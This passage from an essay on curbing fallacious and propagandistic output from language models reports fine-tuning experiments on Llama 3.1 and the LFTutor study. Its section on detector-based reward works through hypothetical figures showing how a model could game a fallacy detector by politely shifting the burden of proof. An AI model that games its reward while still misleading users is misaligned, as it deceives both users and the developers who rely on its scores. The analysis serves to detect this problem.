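They then built pairs of articles, one propagandistic and one plain, about the same 1,000 or so statements. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on these in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the plain articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make the plain article more likely relative to the propaganda. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once. Afterwards, they asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new statements.

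| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The propaganda detector had also helped to label the training articles, so its classifications of the resulting articles aren't fully independent. But two people read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing where they came from. One judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, and the other judged all 50 not to be.

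The reduction is large, but it is mostly in style. Both articles in a pair concern the same statement, so the model could learn to prefer the plain one by its tone, without learning to judge whether its reasons supported the statement. Several of the detectors would probably flag an advertisement that calls forgetfulness "a cruel thief" and Veltorin "your last hope." Probably none would flag the sentence "Veltorin restores memory in people over sixty, and no study has shown that it fails," even though it shifts the burden of proof.

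Jose and colleagues found that their detectors often react to surface features. The flag-waving detector marked phrases such as "our community" and "our state" in any context, including a prayer after an earthquake. The doubt detector mainly marked questions. Because the detectors process one sentence at a time, they can't track a claim that a speaker drops and later returns to.

### When the detector sets the reward

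In Jose and colleagues' experiment, the detectors labelled articles before training and counted techniques after it. Training did not reward Llama for evading detection. If a developer deducted reward whenever a detector flagged a reply, the model would gain by removing whatever triggered the detector, and rewording a bad argument is often easier than replacing it with a good one.

Hypothetical figures in Shapira and colleagues' formula for the effect of training show what could happen. Suppose that when customers ask for evidence, the assistant can admit that there is none, shift the burden crudely ("Prove it doesn't work!") or shift it politely ("I'd be interested to see any research that points the other way"). Either tactic earns one point more for customer approval than the admission does. The detector scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the developer deducts twice that score. With β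 at 2, training changes the shares of the three replies as follows.

| Reply | Share before | Detector's score | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits there is no evidence | 50% | 0.1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Shifts the burden crudely | 45% | 0.9 | −0.8 | 13% |
| Shifts the burden politely | 5% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 37% |

The detector's average score falls from 0.46 to 0.21, so by the developer's records the problem has more than halved. But half of the replies still shift the burden of proof, and Ruth may find them harder to resist than before, because a polite request for contrary research sounds open-minded. A detector that wrongly flags honest replies makes matters worse, because those replies lose reward too.

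This is a prediction rather than a finding about fallacy detectors, but it is plausible because models trained against fixed judges have learned to exploit those judges' weaknesses. A developer can look for the problem by keeping a second detector out of training and comparing the two sets of scores. If both detectors react to the same wording, both sets of scores will improve together and the comparison won't reveal the problem. People would then have to read a sample of the replies and check whether the reasons support the conclusion. The two readers of the ORPO articles didn't need to do this because they judged only whether each article was propaganda.

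### Teaching readers to notice

The last remedy teaches Ruth instead of changing the model. LFTutor, the program by Shi and colleagues that tracks disagreements with a student, teaches by asking questions. It divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for it and the warrant, which is the assumption that connects them. If the student's argument lacks grounds, LFTutor asks for evidence. If the argument lacks a warrant, LFTutor challenges the hidden assumption, and if the argument is complete but bad, it offers a refutation.

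Suppose Ruth told LFTutor that Veltorin must restore memory because nutrition affects the brain. Her argument has a claim and true grounds. LFTutor would ask why she thinks Veltorin supplies anything her brain is missing, a question she never asked the assistant.

An ordinary model is a poor tutor on fallacies because it gives in to students who defend them. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o tutor simulated students who defended fallacious statements from US presidential debates, and another model judged the dialogues. With simple instructions, GPT-4o kept its position in only 8.7% of 1,000 dialogues. Warning it about giving in and other common mistakes raised the figure to 48.1%, and LFTutor's step-by-step method raised it to 87.9%.

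Twenty people then debated both LFTutor and the simply instructed tutor for five to ten rounds each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 and the other tutor's at 3.35. LFTutor also scored much higher on asking them for evidence.

These ratings of the tutor don't show that anyone learned to recognise a fallacy, since people can enjoy a lesson without reasoning any better afterwards. The scoring also counts any change of position by the tutor as a fault, which assumes that the tutor is right. This works when the statement is known to be fallacious, but a tutor that wrongly talked students out of a sound argument would score just as well if it never changed position.

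A lesson could also make people too suspicious, like Boudry's students, who saw fallacies everywhere. A better test would give people a mixture of fallacies and scheme-matched negatives before and after the lesson, and give the same arguments to people who hadn't taken it. Someone who went from catching 60% of the fallacies to 90%, but also from rejecting 20% of the sound arguments to 80%, would be more suspicious but no better at telling fallacies from sound arguments. They would now dismiss Dr Mensah's warning about warfarin along with Dr Rowe's.
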